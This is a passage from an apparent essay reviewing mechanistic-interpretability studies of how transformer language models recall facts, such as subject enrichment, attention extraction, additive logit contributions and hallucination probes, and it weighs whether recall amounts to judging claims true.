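$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

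Fifty tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would score about 2 percent. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent, well above the rate at the other positions tested. Little of this was already present in the token embeddings. In GPT-2, the average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1 percent, and the best-scoring single token in each subject averaged 19.3 percent.

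To find the source of the added words, Geva and colleagues set the updates from ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token. Removing early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate in layer 40 by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent for attention updates. This is the main evidence that the early MLPs carry out enrichment.

The measure counts a token as an attribute if it occurs in a paragraph about the subject, even if it does not name a property of the subject. If a paragraph compared Beats Music with a rival service, the rival's name would count too. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A vector that promotes both capitals contains material related to Sukarno, but its projection does not distinguish the right capital from the wrong one.

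Vocabulary projection is an approximation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge, and it works worst in early layers. Part of the rise in the attributes rate might therefore reflect vectors becoming easier to read without gaining new content. Geva and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

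### How the answer gets out

An enriched vector for Beats Music could supply many words, but the prompt requires only one. Geva and colleagues projected what each attention layer adds at the last position onto the vocabulary, and counted an extraction event when the top token was the model's final answer. The extraction rate, or the share of prompts with such an event in at least one layer, was 68.2 percent for attention updates in GPT-2 and 31.3 percent for MLP updates.

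They then repeated the count for attention with various links into the last position blocked:

| Positions blocked | Extraction rate, GPT-2 (%) | Extraction rate, GPT-J (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| all subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| all non-subject tokens | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| all except the subject's last token and the last position | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| all except the first token | 0 | 0 |

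Extraction depends on both sources. The last position gets its information about Beats Music from the subject, and most of its information about which fact the prompt calls for from the other tokens. The model still extracted some answers when either source was missing, possibly because words between the subject and the end of the prompt had already taken in the necessary information.

Attention seems to do more than pass on a word that already dominates the subject's vector. In that vector, the answer had an average rank of 999.5 among roughly 50,000 tokens, while in the attention update it ranked first. A few answers far down the list can inflate such an average, so the typical answer may have ranked higher, but attention still usually has to lift the requested word above many others. Attention also depends on the earlier enrichment step. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers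 the subject's vectors from early layers, before the MLPs had enriched them, the extraction rate fell by up to 50 percent.

The heads contribute associations of their own. From a head's matrix $W_{VO}$ and the embedding matrix $E$, one can estimate which output tokens the head promotes for each input token:

$$G = E^{\top} W_{VO}\, E$$

Each row of $G$ corresponds to one input token. For every extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether any head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for at least one of the subject's tokens. They found such a head for 30.2 percent of events in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J. The check may miss some mappings and exaggerate others, because it uses raw embeddings, while a head in the running model receives enriched vectors. When the check finds such a head, the link between subject and answer is present in that head's weights as well as in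 the MLPs.

### One prompt from start to finish

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" shows how the steps work together in GPT-2. At the subject's last token, the MLP layers add words associated with the company. One of the neurons that contributes most is in layer 20, and the top tokens for its value vector include "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". "Apple" is therefore added along with other technology words. The relation can't have influenced which words were added, because "owned by" comes later in the text.

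To study the relation, Geva and colleagues used the gradient of the score for "Apple" to estimate how much each position contributes to that score at each layer. "Owned" contributes in the first few layers. Its contribution then fades while that of the last position, "by", grows, as if the information had moved there. The positions of "Beats Music" keep contributing until deep into the network. By layer 48, nearly all the contribution comes from "by", and the model predicts "Apple".

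This estimate doesn't identify the heads that carry out the last step, but another Apple product, the iPod Classic, illustrates how they work. In response to the token "iPod", one head in layer 37 promotes "Macintosh", "Mac", "Apple" and "MacBook", as well as "Beck" and "Philipp", which have no obvious connection with the product. This mapping is fixed in the weights, so it is the same whether the prompt is about the iPod's maker or its battery life. The context affects how much the head attends to "iPod", and the final score for "Apple" also depends on what other components add.

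### Correct answers without recall

A few of the heads that most often extract answers contain mappings that would produce correct answers without any stored fact about the subject. One of them links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and "Hiro" to "Japanese". Such a head could make the right nationality a more likely output of the model, even for a person who never appeared in its training data.

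A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored the fact, or it may be relying on the Swedish-sounding name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly and classified 510 as likely to rely on such shortcuts. They considered 365 unlikely to involve memorized facts, because the subjects' Wikipedia pages attract few readers. The two groups may overlap.

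They built new datasets that separate exact recall from shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text continuation. An example counted as exact recall if the subject was well known, the model answered correctly, the right answer was among its top three for at least five paraphrases, and there was no sign of a known shortcut. For shortcuts, they used invented people, since the model can't have memorized anything about them. They then repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 and two Llama 2 models, and attention knockout on GPT-2 only.

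Blocking the flow from the subject to the last position in GPT-2 reduced the probability of the answer by 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesses, and 7 percent for ordinary text. The result for exact recall strongly supports the 2023 finding by Geva and colleagues that this flow is important. The early flow from the relation mattered less for exact recall than they had reported, and more for guesses. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the 2023 figures are in effect an average over recall and guessing.

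Causal tracing gave similar results, with a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token only for exact recall. When Saynova and colleagues mixed equal parts of recall, shortcuts and guesses, the averages still showed this peak, although the shortcuts and guesses, two thirds of the sample, didn't clearly show it on their own. They admit that the filters they used to sort the predictions let some doubtful cases through, and that the results depend on how probable the predictions are within each group.

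The groups differed enough for a small classifier to sort GPT-2's predictions into the four types with 72 percent accuracy, against 25 percent for chance. The classifier worked from causal tracing results, which take many corrupted and restored runs to compute and are not available to the network while it processes a prompt. These results show that recall and guessing are different processes, but someone who thinks that recall is judgment would also need evidence that some state inside the network registers the difference and affects what it does next.

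### Other models and redundant paths

GPT-2 and GPT-J are old and small by current standards, and part of the account differs for newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main interventions on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. At the subject's last token, early MLPs contributed most in most GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers contributed more in most Qwen models. DeepSeek models built on Qwen resembled Qwen, though one gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues used only 100 correctly answered prompts per model and could not establish what causes the difference.

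Choe and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the type of intervention. Restoring attention outputs in the Qwen-based models suggested that early attention plays a large role. Putting corrupted outputs back into the most important attention layer had little effect, causing a drop of 8 percent in one Qwen model, compared with 84 percent for the MLP. Zeroing the outputs of five layers at once again showed a large role for attention. They think information took other routes when they disturbed only one layer.

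Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined such routes directly in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts for each model. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

Their first intervention freezes Merkel's vector at some layer and gives the frozen version to all higher layers. The earliest layer at which they could freeze the vector and still get the answer "German" was, on average, 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Enrichment for the requested fact is thus complete quite early, consistent with the three-step account, although the last position may use the result much later.

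Next they looked for the layers that this early processing needs. They passed Merkel's vector through only a few selected layers. The layers in between received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. By always trying the longest possible jump, they reduced each computation to a minimal path, from which no layer could be removed without losing the answer. These paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. A third of Llama's paths and 79 percent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

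When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different working path for about 80 percent of prompts in Llama and 83 percent in Qwen. These paths were longer and finished around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For roughly a third of prompts, the first part of one path could be joined to the last part of the other. There is therefore no single place in the network where a researcher could find or remove a fact like Merkel's mother tongue.

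The study also makes enrichment and extraction harder to separate. If the last position used only the finished subject vector, that vector should be enough to produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues supplied the finished vector to all the higher layers and gave the lower ones information about the wrong person. The answer failed in 44.5 percent of cases in Llama and 56.1 percent in Qwen. The false information might have caused some of these failures by interfering with the correct vector. But when they supplied the finished vector to every layer, which removed the false information, the failure rates were still 37.0 and 62.7 percent. Later tokens therefore seem to use intermediate versions of the subject's vector as well in many cases. About 15 percent of paths required correct information to leave the subject's position as early as the first layer, before any fact about Merkel should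 be available. In these models, the three steps overlap in time.

They also tried to decode the subject's full name from its vector along each path, but succeeded for only 13 percent of the main paths in Llama and 9 percent in Qwen. The decoding method may miss names that the network represents in another form. Still, a model can evidently retrieve "German" without passing through a state from which this method can recover "Angela Merkel". This makes it harder to interpret the process as first identifying a person and then looking up a fact about her.

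It remains unclear whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues found them by disturbing the network, and they acknowledge that the paths could be useless leftovers from training. Their search method doesn't try every combination of layers, so there may be more paths than it found. Whether or not models normally use these paths, if another route can take over when researchers block the first with attention knockout, the drop in the answer's probability understates how much the blocked route normally contributes.

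### Why these experiments could not have found a verdict

The first test of judgment requires a state that responds to the stated object. Every prompt in these experiments stopped before the object, so the experiments could not show such a response. Enrichment also could not respond to the object, because the object comes later in the text. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized network in which facts about Michael Jordan are "automatically retrieved" whenever the feature for him is active. This retrieval would happen equally in true statements, false statements and questions about Jordan.

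The second test requires a mechanism that can accept or reject a claim. Geva and colleagues excluded wrong answers, which made sense for a study of successful recall. Including them would not have been enough to meet the test, because a model that writes "Google" after "owned by" hasn't rejected a claim either. A knockout that makes "Apple" less probable keeps information about Beats Music from reaching the last position, but it doesn't turn acceptance into rejection.

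Suppose GPT-2 did contain a component that becomes active when a claim fits its stored facts. If the component worked only on complete claims, the prompts would never have triggered it. If it also responded to the object the model was about to produce, it would have been active for almost every prompt in a sample of correct answers, leaving no inactive cases for comparison. And if it had no influence on the next word, disabling it would have left the probability of "Apple" unchanged, so the researchers would have had no reason to notice it. The results would have looked much the same with or without a verdict:

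$$\frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{verdict mechanism})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{no verdict mechanism})} \approx 1$$

When this ratio is close to 1, the results shouldn't change our confidence that the mechanism exists. Failing to find something is evidence against it only if the search would probably have found it. These experiments didn't test whether the models judge claims true, so their results are compatible with the view that language models merely associate words but don't support it.

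These experiments provide a little more evidence on the third test, which concerns wording and negation. Information from the subject reached the last position in the same range of layers whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first, and Saynova and colleagues counted an answer as exact recall only if it agreed across paraphrases. Neither study tested negation. Meng and colleagues write on their project page that "knowing differs from saying", and require a known fact to hold across different contexts without carrying over to other facts. A network could meet this requirement by producing the right object in many contexts and still be unable to recognize a false claim about the same subject.

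As for incompatible claims, the subject's vector can promote Jakarta and Bangkok together, and extraction then raises one word above the rest. A defender of the view that recall is judgment could describe this as settling on an answer, but a guess also ends with one word ranked highest. The knockouts show that retrieved information guides later processing, as the fifth test requires, but only in predicting the next word. None of the experiments checked whether it affects a decision that depends on the fact, such as the umbrella choice in Herrmann and Levinstein's example.

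The results show what information the network could use to judge a claim. In "Beats Music is owned by Google. True or false?", the first five words are the same as the completion prompt, so the network has already enriched "Beats Music" and predicted "Apple" before it processes "Google". Attention at "Google" and every later token can access the vectors behind that prediction, so the information needed to compare the two companies would be available.

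## How separate contributions add up to one answer

Blocking a connection can show that an answer depends on it, but not how the connection affects other candidate answers. If disabling an attention head makes "Apple" less probable after "Beats Music is owned by", the head may have raised the score of "Apple" in particular or of every company name equally. Direct logit attribution can distinguish these cases because it measures how much each component adds to each candidate's score, without disturbing the network.

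### Measuring each contribution

The score that the softmax function turns into a probability is called a logit. For an object $o$, it measures how well the network's final vector matches a fixed output vector $w_o$. Because the final vector is the sum of everything the components have added to the residual stream, the logit is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(o) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c y_c \cdot w_o$$

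Here $y_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position, and $\sigma$ is a scaling factor from the network's final normalization step. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the logit of $o$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between the candidates' logits.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, refined the method by splitting each attention head's contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's. They could do this because a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to. The method measures only direct effects, so if a head supplies information to a later component, what that component does with it isn't counted as part of the head's contribution. Splitting by position could also be misleading in longer texts, where earlier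 heads may already have moved information from one token to another.

### Subject heads, relation heads and the rest

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts for ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The correct answer usually ranked first. They compared contributions to the correct answer, "Italy", with contributions to other words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Rome", and to other countries, such as "Spain".

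Some attention heads, called subject heads, take their contribution to the correct answer almost entirely from the subject's tokens, by a ratio of more than ten to one. One such head in layer 17 promotes "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum. Another in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for basketball players but doesn't promote the correct sport for other athletes.

Relation heads have the opposite ratio. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest one promotes "soccer", "tennis" and "football", but also "ballet", "violin" and "roles", presumably because people play all of these. Its output hardly changes with the athlete. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the five strongest relation heads with their outputs on a prompt about a different athlete, performance did not decline on average.

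Mixed heads draw on both places. In the Jordan prompt, a mixed head in layer 22 adds 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from his name and 1.03 from the relation. Its total for "basketball" is only slightly higher than its total for "games", 1.43 against 1.35. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raise many answers of the right kind, without favoring the correct one. (The MLPs that enrich the subject work earlier, at the subject's own position.)

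None of these sources dominates. Subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and the MLPs 30 percent, excluding several components that mainly suppress the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also removed each source's direct contribution in turn and measured the loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable. The loss rose in every case they report, but the amount varied widely. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution increased it by 17 percent for athletes' sports and by 250 percent for the countries of landmarks.

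The ten-to-one ratio is a convention, and Chughtai and colleagues admit that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy. But Yao, Zhang and colleagues found similar kinds of heads with a different method in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024). They removed connections from GPT-2 one at a time and kept only those that mattered for an answer. The remaining components included heads that carry information from the subject to the last token, heads that respond to the relation, and heads that do both.

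### An example with small numbers

Suppose the prompt is "Lisbon is in the country of". This table uses invented contributions to five logits:

| Candidate | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| Spain | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Tagus | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
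| fado | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The subject heads alone would rank "Tagus", the river at Lisbon, narrowly first, while the relation heads alone would put "Spain" first. Only "Portugal" gets substantial support from both, and after the softmax it has 77 percent of the probability among these five candidates, against 14 percent for "Spain". Chughtai and colleagues call this constructive interference, in which contributions that are weak or unspecific on their own reinforce each other on the correct answer.

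### Attributes the prompt did not ask for

The contribution to "Tagus" is an example of what Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. A subject head extracts the attributes it specializes in whenever a suitable subject appears, even if the prompt is about a different attribute. In Pythia-2.8b, a subject head promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

The model's rankings contain traces of the separate contributions. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top three words in the researchers' lists were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". "Belgium" fits the relation and "Paris" the subject, but neither is the tower's country. After "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of", the top answer was "Manchester", while "computer science" still ranked 14th in the whole vocabulary.

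Misfiring complicates the last step of the three-step account, in which attention extracts the requested attribute. The relation can change how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. One head in layer 17, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. But Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries. In their prompts, most of the selection of the requested attribute happens when the model adds the contributions together.

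### Looking up an athlete's sport

A subject head can extract an unrequested attribute only if the vector at the subject's last token already contains it. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues examined how such attributes get into that vector in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind. They also used Pythia-2.8b, with prompts about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. The model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent for every athlete.

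The researchers built a simple classifier by combining the weights of one important attention head from layer 16 with the output vectors for the three sports. They applied it to the vector at the athlete's last name token, in place of all the later processing, and it identified the correct sport for 98 percent of athletes. Even at layer 6, it was about 90 percent accurate. Accuracy dropped only slightly when the text contained only the athlete's name. The network therefore looks up the sport before any question about it appears, whether or not a claim follows.

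The lookup itself was harder to explain. The first two layers bring the parts of the name together, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combination into a vector that encodes the sport. These MLPs have to treat the name as a unit, because knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball gives no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does. In principle, a single neuron could do this by computing

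$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m + j - 1)$$

where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael, $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone else.

The Google DeepMind team found evidence against its first hypothesis, that many neurons look up an athlete in a single step, each responding to several athletes and outputting everything the model has stored about them. Cutting the paths between the MLP layers impaired the lookup, so the layers build on each other's results. Also, nine facts about Michael Jordan generally depended on different neurons.

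They then considered whether the early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers look up. If the code were completely arbitrary, no classifier should be able to read the sport from the early layers. Instead, the sport became gradually easier to read from one layer to the next. The team did find a neuron that responds more strongly to baseball players, and disabling it raised the model's loss on them from 0.17 to 0.28. But the neuron also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's heading "External links".

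The team writes that it "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of its goal, reverse-engineering the lookup. In a later post, Google DeepMind argues that there may be little more to find. Knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help you work out Donovan Mitchell's, so a network that memorizes such facts may have no meaningful intermediate steps, and the only complete explanation might be the list of names and answers.

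This gap matters less for deciding whether retrieval amounts to judgment than for explaining how networks work, because the unexplained lookup happens at the athlete's name, before any claim about the sport appears.

### Association or conjunction

Misfiring is some of the best evidence for the association-only view. A subject head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan whether or not the prompt is about his sport, and a relation head promotes many sports whoever the athlete is. "Basketball" gets the highest score because both heads promote it, though neither treats (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball) as a unit that could be true or false.

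A defender of the ingredient view, or of the view that recall is judgment, can reply that being on both lists is exactly what matters. Call the total contribution from the subject $a_s(o)$ and the total from the relation $b_r(o)$. Since the softmax function uses exponentials, the sum of the two contributions becomes a product of probability factors:

$$P(o \mid s, r) \propto e^{a_s(o)} \cdot e^{b_r(o)}$$

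An object with strong support from only the subject or only the relation gets a lower total than an object with good support from both. The sum therefore works roughly like a logical "and", and the answer depends on the subject and relation together, although each component deals with only one of them.

A toy example from Chughtai and colleagues supports this reply. An imagined network decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always scores 1.5. For 4, "true" scores only 1, so the network answers "false", while for 12 it scores 2, so the network answers "true". No single part tests for divisibility by 6, yet the network answers correctly for every number. So the fact that a model builds its answer from separate contributions doesn't show that it isn't judging the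 claim.

The reply establishes that recall can be sensitive to the pair of subject and relation, but simple addition can't provide all the sensitivity that recall needs. Suppose Clara was born in Germany and is a citizen of Canada, while Paul was born in Canada and is a citizen of Germany. Under pure addition, changing "was born in" to "is a citizen of" changes the lead of "Germany" over "Canada" by

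$$\bigl[b_{\text{citizen}}(\text{Germany}) - b_{\text{citizen}}(\text{Canada})\bigr] - \bigl[b_{\text{born}}(\text{Germany}) - b_{\text{born}}(\text{Canada})\bigr]$$

The subject's contributions cancel out, so the change is the same for both people. But the lead has to fall for Clara and rise for Paul, so a purely additive network would get at least one of the four answers wrong. All four can be correct only if the relation affects what the network takes from the subject. No two of the ten relations in the Pythia study apply to the same subject and have the same kind of answer, so the study's prompts never required this.

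Larger models may combine the two sources more closely. In Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the words of the relation. They proposed that earlier heads had already copied facts about the player to those words. When they blocked attention from the relation's words to the player's name, the head promoted the same sports for every player.

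Even a model fully sensitive to the pair would not necessarily be judging whether the triple is true. In the divisibility example, the answer is "false" unless "true" has enough support. A completion has no such threshold, because the model gives the highest-scoring object however weak its support is. If a model had stored nothing about a town, only the relation and the last word of the prompt would affect which country it chose. With just the relation heads and MLPs from the table, it would answer "Spain", with 2.9 points against 2.8 for "Norway", although nothing connects the town with Spain.

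Misfiring also weakens the argument that completion probabilities already contain the model's judgment of every candidate claim. A triple can score high even when it could not be true. "Paris" is not a country, but it scores higher than most countries after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", partly because of its association with the tower.

### Correct answers from one side alone

A correct object does not necessarily show that the model combined the subject with the relation. To separate exact recall from shortcuts and guesses, Saynova and colleagues checked for answers that the subject or the relation could produce alone. They replaced the subject with a pronoun to find answers that depend on the wording of the prompt. If "Canada" is among the ten most probable tokens after "She has a citizenship of", the wording may explain why the model gives "Canada" as a particular woman's citizenship.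 They also had the model complete sentences such as "Balo Windhair is a common name in the following country:" to find answers that depend on how a name sounds.

Of the 510 CounterFact prompts suspected of allowing a shortcut, 335 were flagged for their wording, 155 for a person's name and 20 for both. Wording such as "professionally plays the sport of ice" makes "hockey" the likely next word whoever the athlete is.

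GPT-2 ranks "Canada" among its three most probable answers about the citizenship of Balo Windhair, an invented person, in at least five wordings of the prompt. The test for exact recall required the same degree of agreement, so consistent answers across paraphrases can come from a consistent habit of wording. GPT-2 also gives "philosophy" as the field of work of Nina Schopenhauer, another invented person, possibly because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. These results are a reason for caution about the wording part of the third test of judgment.

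The internal evidence fits the additive account. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, answers that depended on the prompt's wording became more probable. For shortcuts in general, the answer seemed to come mostly from MLP layers at the last position. Chughtai and colleagues also found MLPs there that raise many suitable answers without favoring the correct one.

The same account makes it harder to sort answers into recall and guesswork. If a well-known Swedish author has a Swedish-sounding name, a stored fact and a shortcut based on the name can both add to the logit of "Sweden". The answer is then partly recall and partly guesswork. Saynova and colleagues looked for clear examples of each type instead of classifying every answer.

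Luck can also produce correct answers. A model that guessed at random among three sports for 1,000 unfamiliar athletes would get about 333 right. Google DeepMind gives this example to explain why it required a probability above 50 percent, which makes lucky guesses less common in the sample but doesn't eliminate them. The team also found larger MLP outputs for athletes' names than for new combinations of their first names and surnames, so the network does process familiar and unfamiliar names somewhat differently. But that difference depends on the name, so it would be the same in a true and a false claim about the athlete.

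Eight of the CounterFact completions counted as correct contain the word "not". GPT-2 completes "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the" with "French", and "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of" with "medicine". The dataset counts both as correct factual recall because GPT-2 produced the expected object, even though the negation makes each completed sentence false. The sample includes only prompts where GPT-2 gave the expected answer, so these eight cases can't show how often it ignores a negation.

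## What the circuit does when its answer is wrong

Most of the experiments so far used prompts that the model completed correctly, so they could not compare true answers with false ones. That comparison is relevant to whether recall amounts to judgment. If a network checked each retrieved object before producing it, and rejected wrong objects more often than right ones, its internal states should differ, on average, between true and false answers.

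This prediction holds only for a check that can disagree with retrieval. Someone who has always believed that Sydney is the capital of Australia answers as readily as someone who correctly names the capital of France, and that false belief is still a judgment. If judging a claim true meant only retrieving its object strongly, true and false answers could look alike inside the network. Finding them alike would therefore be evidence against a separate and fairly accurate check, but not against every kind of judgment.

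### Errors with and without a link to the subject

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares true answers with hallucinations (fluent but false outputs), which it divides into two types by cause. An unassociated hallucination can occur when the model has stored nothing about the subject. For example, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" just because Portland is a city. For Barack Obama it may write "Chicago", which is an associated hallucination because the city is wrong but closely associated with him.

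Cheang and colleagues built their dataset from facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth in Wikidata, an open database. They left out relations such as citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from a name. Two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". A program compared each answer with the database, and another language model classified the unclear cases.

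To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. If $P$ is the distribution before blocking, $Q$ the distribution afterward and $M$ their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers.

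| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

This makes part of the comparison circular, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. Associated errors had to show a strong flow of information from the subject, because the researchers selected them for it. But the selection is useful here because it picks out wrong answers that rely on the subject about as much as correct ones do. Any remaining difference between the two groups would therefore be a better candidate for a sign of truth. The match is only rough, since some correct answers also fall below the average.

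Other measurements depended less directly on the selection. When the researchers corrupted the vectors at the subject or at the end of the prompt, the effects followed a similar pattern across layers for correct answers and associated errors, but were much weaker for unassociated errors. Subject vectors in LLaMA were about equally long for correct answers and associated errors, but up to 5 percent shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers.

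The vectors at the end of the prompt showed the same grouping. They started out very similar across prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means they point in the same direction). By layer 25 of LLaMA's 32, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, perhaps because the vectors now carried information about each person. Among unassociated errors, it was still about 0.5.

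Much of this depends on how well known the person is, because a model must have stored something about a person before it can retrieve the wrong thing about them. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 percent of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and only 1 percent were associated errors. For the people with the most page views, 52 percent were correct, 34 percent were unassociated errors and 14 percent were associated errors.

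These errors also fit the additive account of recall. If a subject head promotes "Chicago" whenever Obama appears, and the relation promotes cities in general, "Chicago" can score higher than "Honolulu" while every part of the network works as usual.

### Telling true answers from false ones

Many researchers have trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect hallucinations. Cheang and colleagues tested several such detectors on each type of error. They trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. The scores below are for LLaMA and use AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 0.5.

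| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the prompt to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral gave similar results, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the vector at the end of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

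The row for answer probability is relevant to the earlier argument that well-calibrated completion probabilities already contain the model's opinion on every candidate claim. LLaMA gave its associated errors about as much probability as its correct answers. Across the whole sample, a high probability was still some evidence that an answer was true, because it helped to rule out unassociated errors, but it was no evidence of truth among answers that drew strongly on the subject.

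"Mainly" is the right word, because 0.69 is clearly better than guessing. To see how much better, imagine a check that flags a fraction $h$ of wrong answers and a fraction $f$ of correct ones. Its score is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - f}{2}$$

A check that flagged 48 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of correct ones would score 0.69, so the result is compatible with a weak signal of truth. It may also have a simpler explanation. If associated errors were more common for spouses than for birth dates, for example, a probe could do better than chance by detecting the relation.

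High scores in other studies may come from the easier type of error. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the vector at the end of a query to predict whether Llama 2 would hallucinate in its response. They averaged 84 percent accuracy over 15 kinds of task and took this as a sign of self-awareness in the model, but they did not separate errors by their link to the subject. In the LLaMA sample from Wikidata, 84 percent of errors were unassociated. A detector that scored 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones would score about 0.89 on that mixture, and the overall score would hide its weaker performance on associated errors.

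Ji and colleagues also found that their detector did not transfer well between tasks. After training on translation, its accuracy on question answering was only 37.5 percent. If it were detecting a general assessment of truth, it should have done better, although translation errors and factual errors differ enough to make this a harsh test.

Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues taught LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had completed correctly. It then refused 82 percent of new prompts that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly. The model therefore did not separate true answers from false ones when the subject was familiar. After training directly on associated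 errors, it still refused only 33 percent of new examples of that type.

This is the best evidence so far that recall does not include a reliable check on the retrieved object. Someone who thinks retrieval amounts to judgment can still say that the model judges Chicago to be Obama's birthplace and is mistaken. That reply is consistent, but it reduces judging a claim true to retrieving its object strongly, which is what the association-only view already says happens. Showing that the retrieval is also a judgment requires other evidence, such as the model rejecting Honolulu when someone proposes it.

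The study provides little evidence on that point because its prompts, like those in the earlier experiments, all stop before the object. It also covered only four relations, all about people, and two fairly small models, and it did not include methods that involve prompting a model to state its confidence in words.

### Features for known and unknown names

A network can represent that it has little relevant information without checking any answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions, called features, activate for something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of name.

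The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature they compared how often it was active at the last token of the name:

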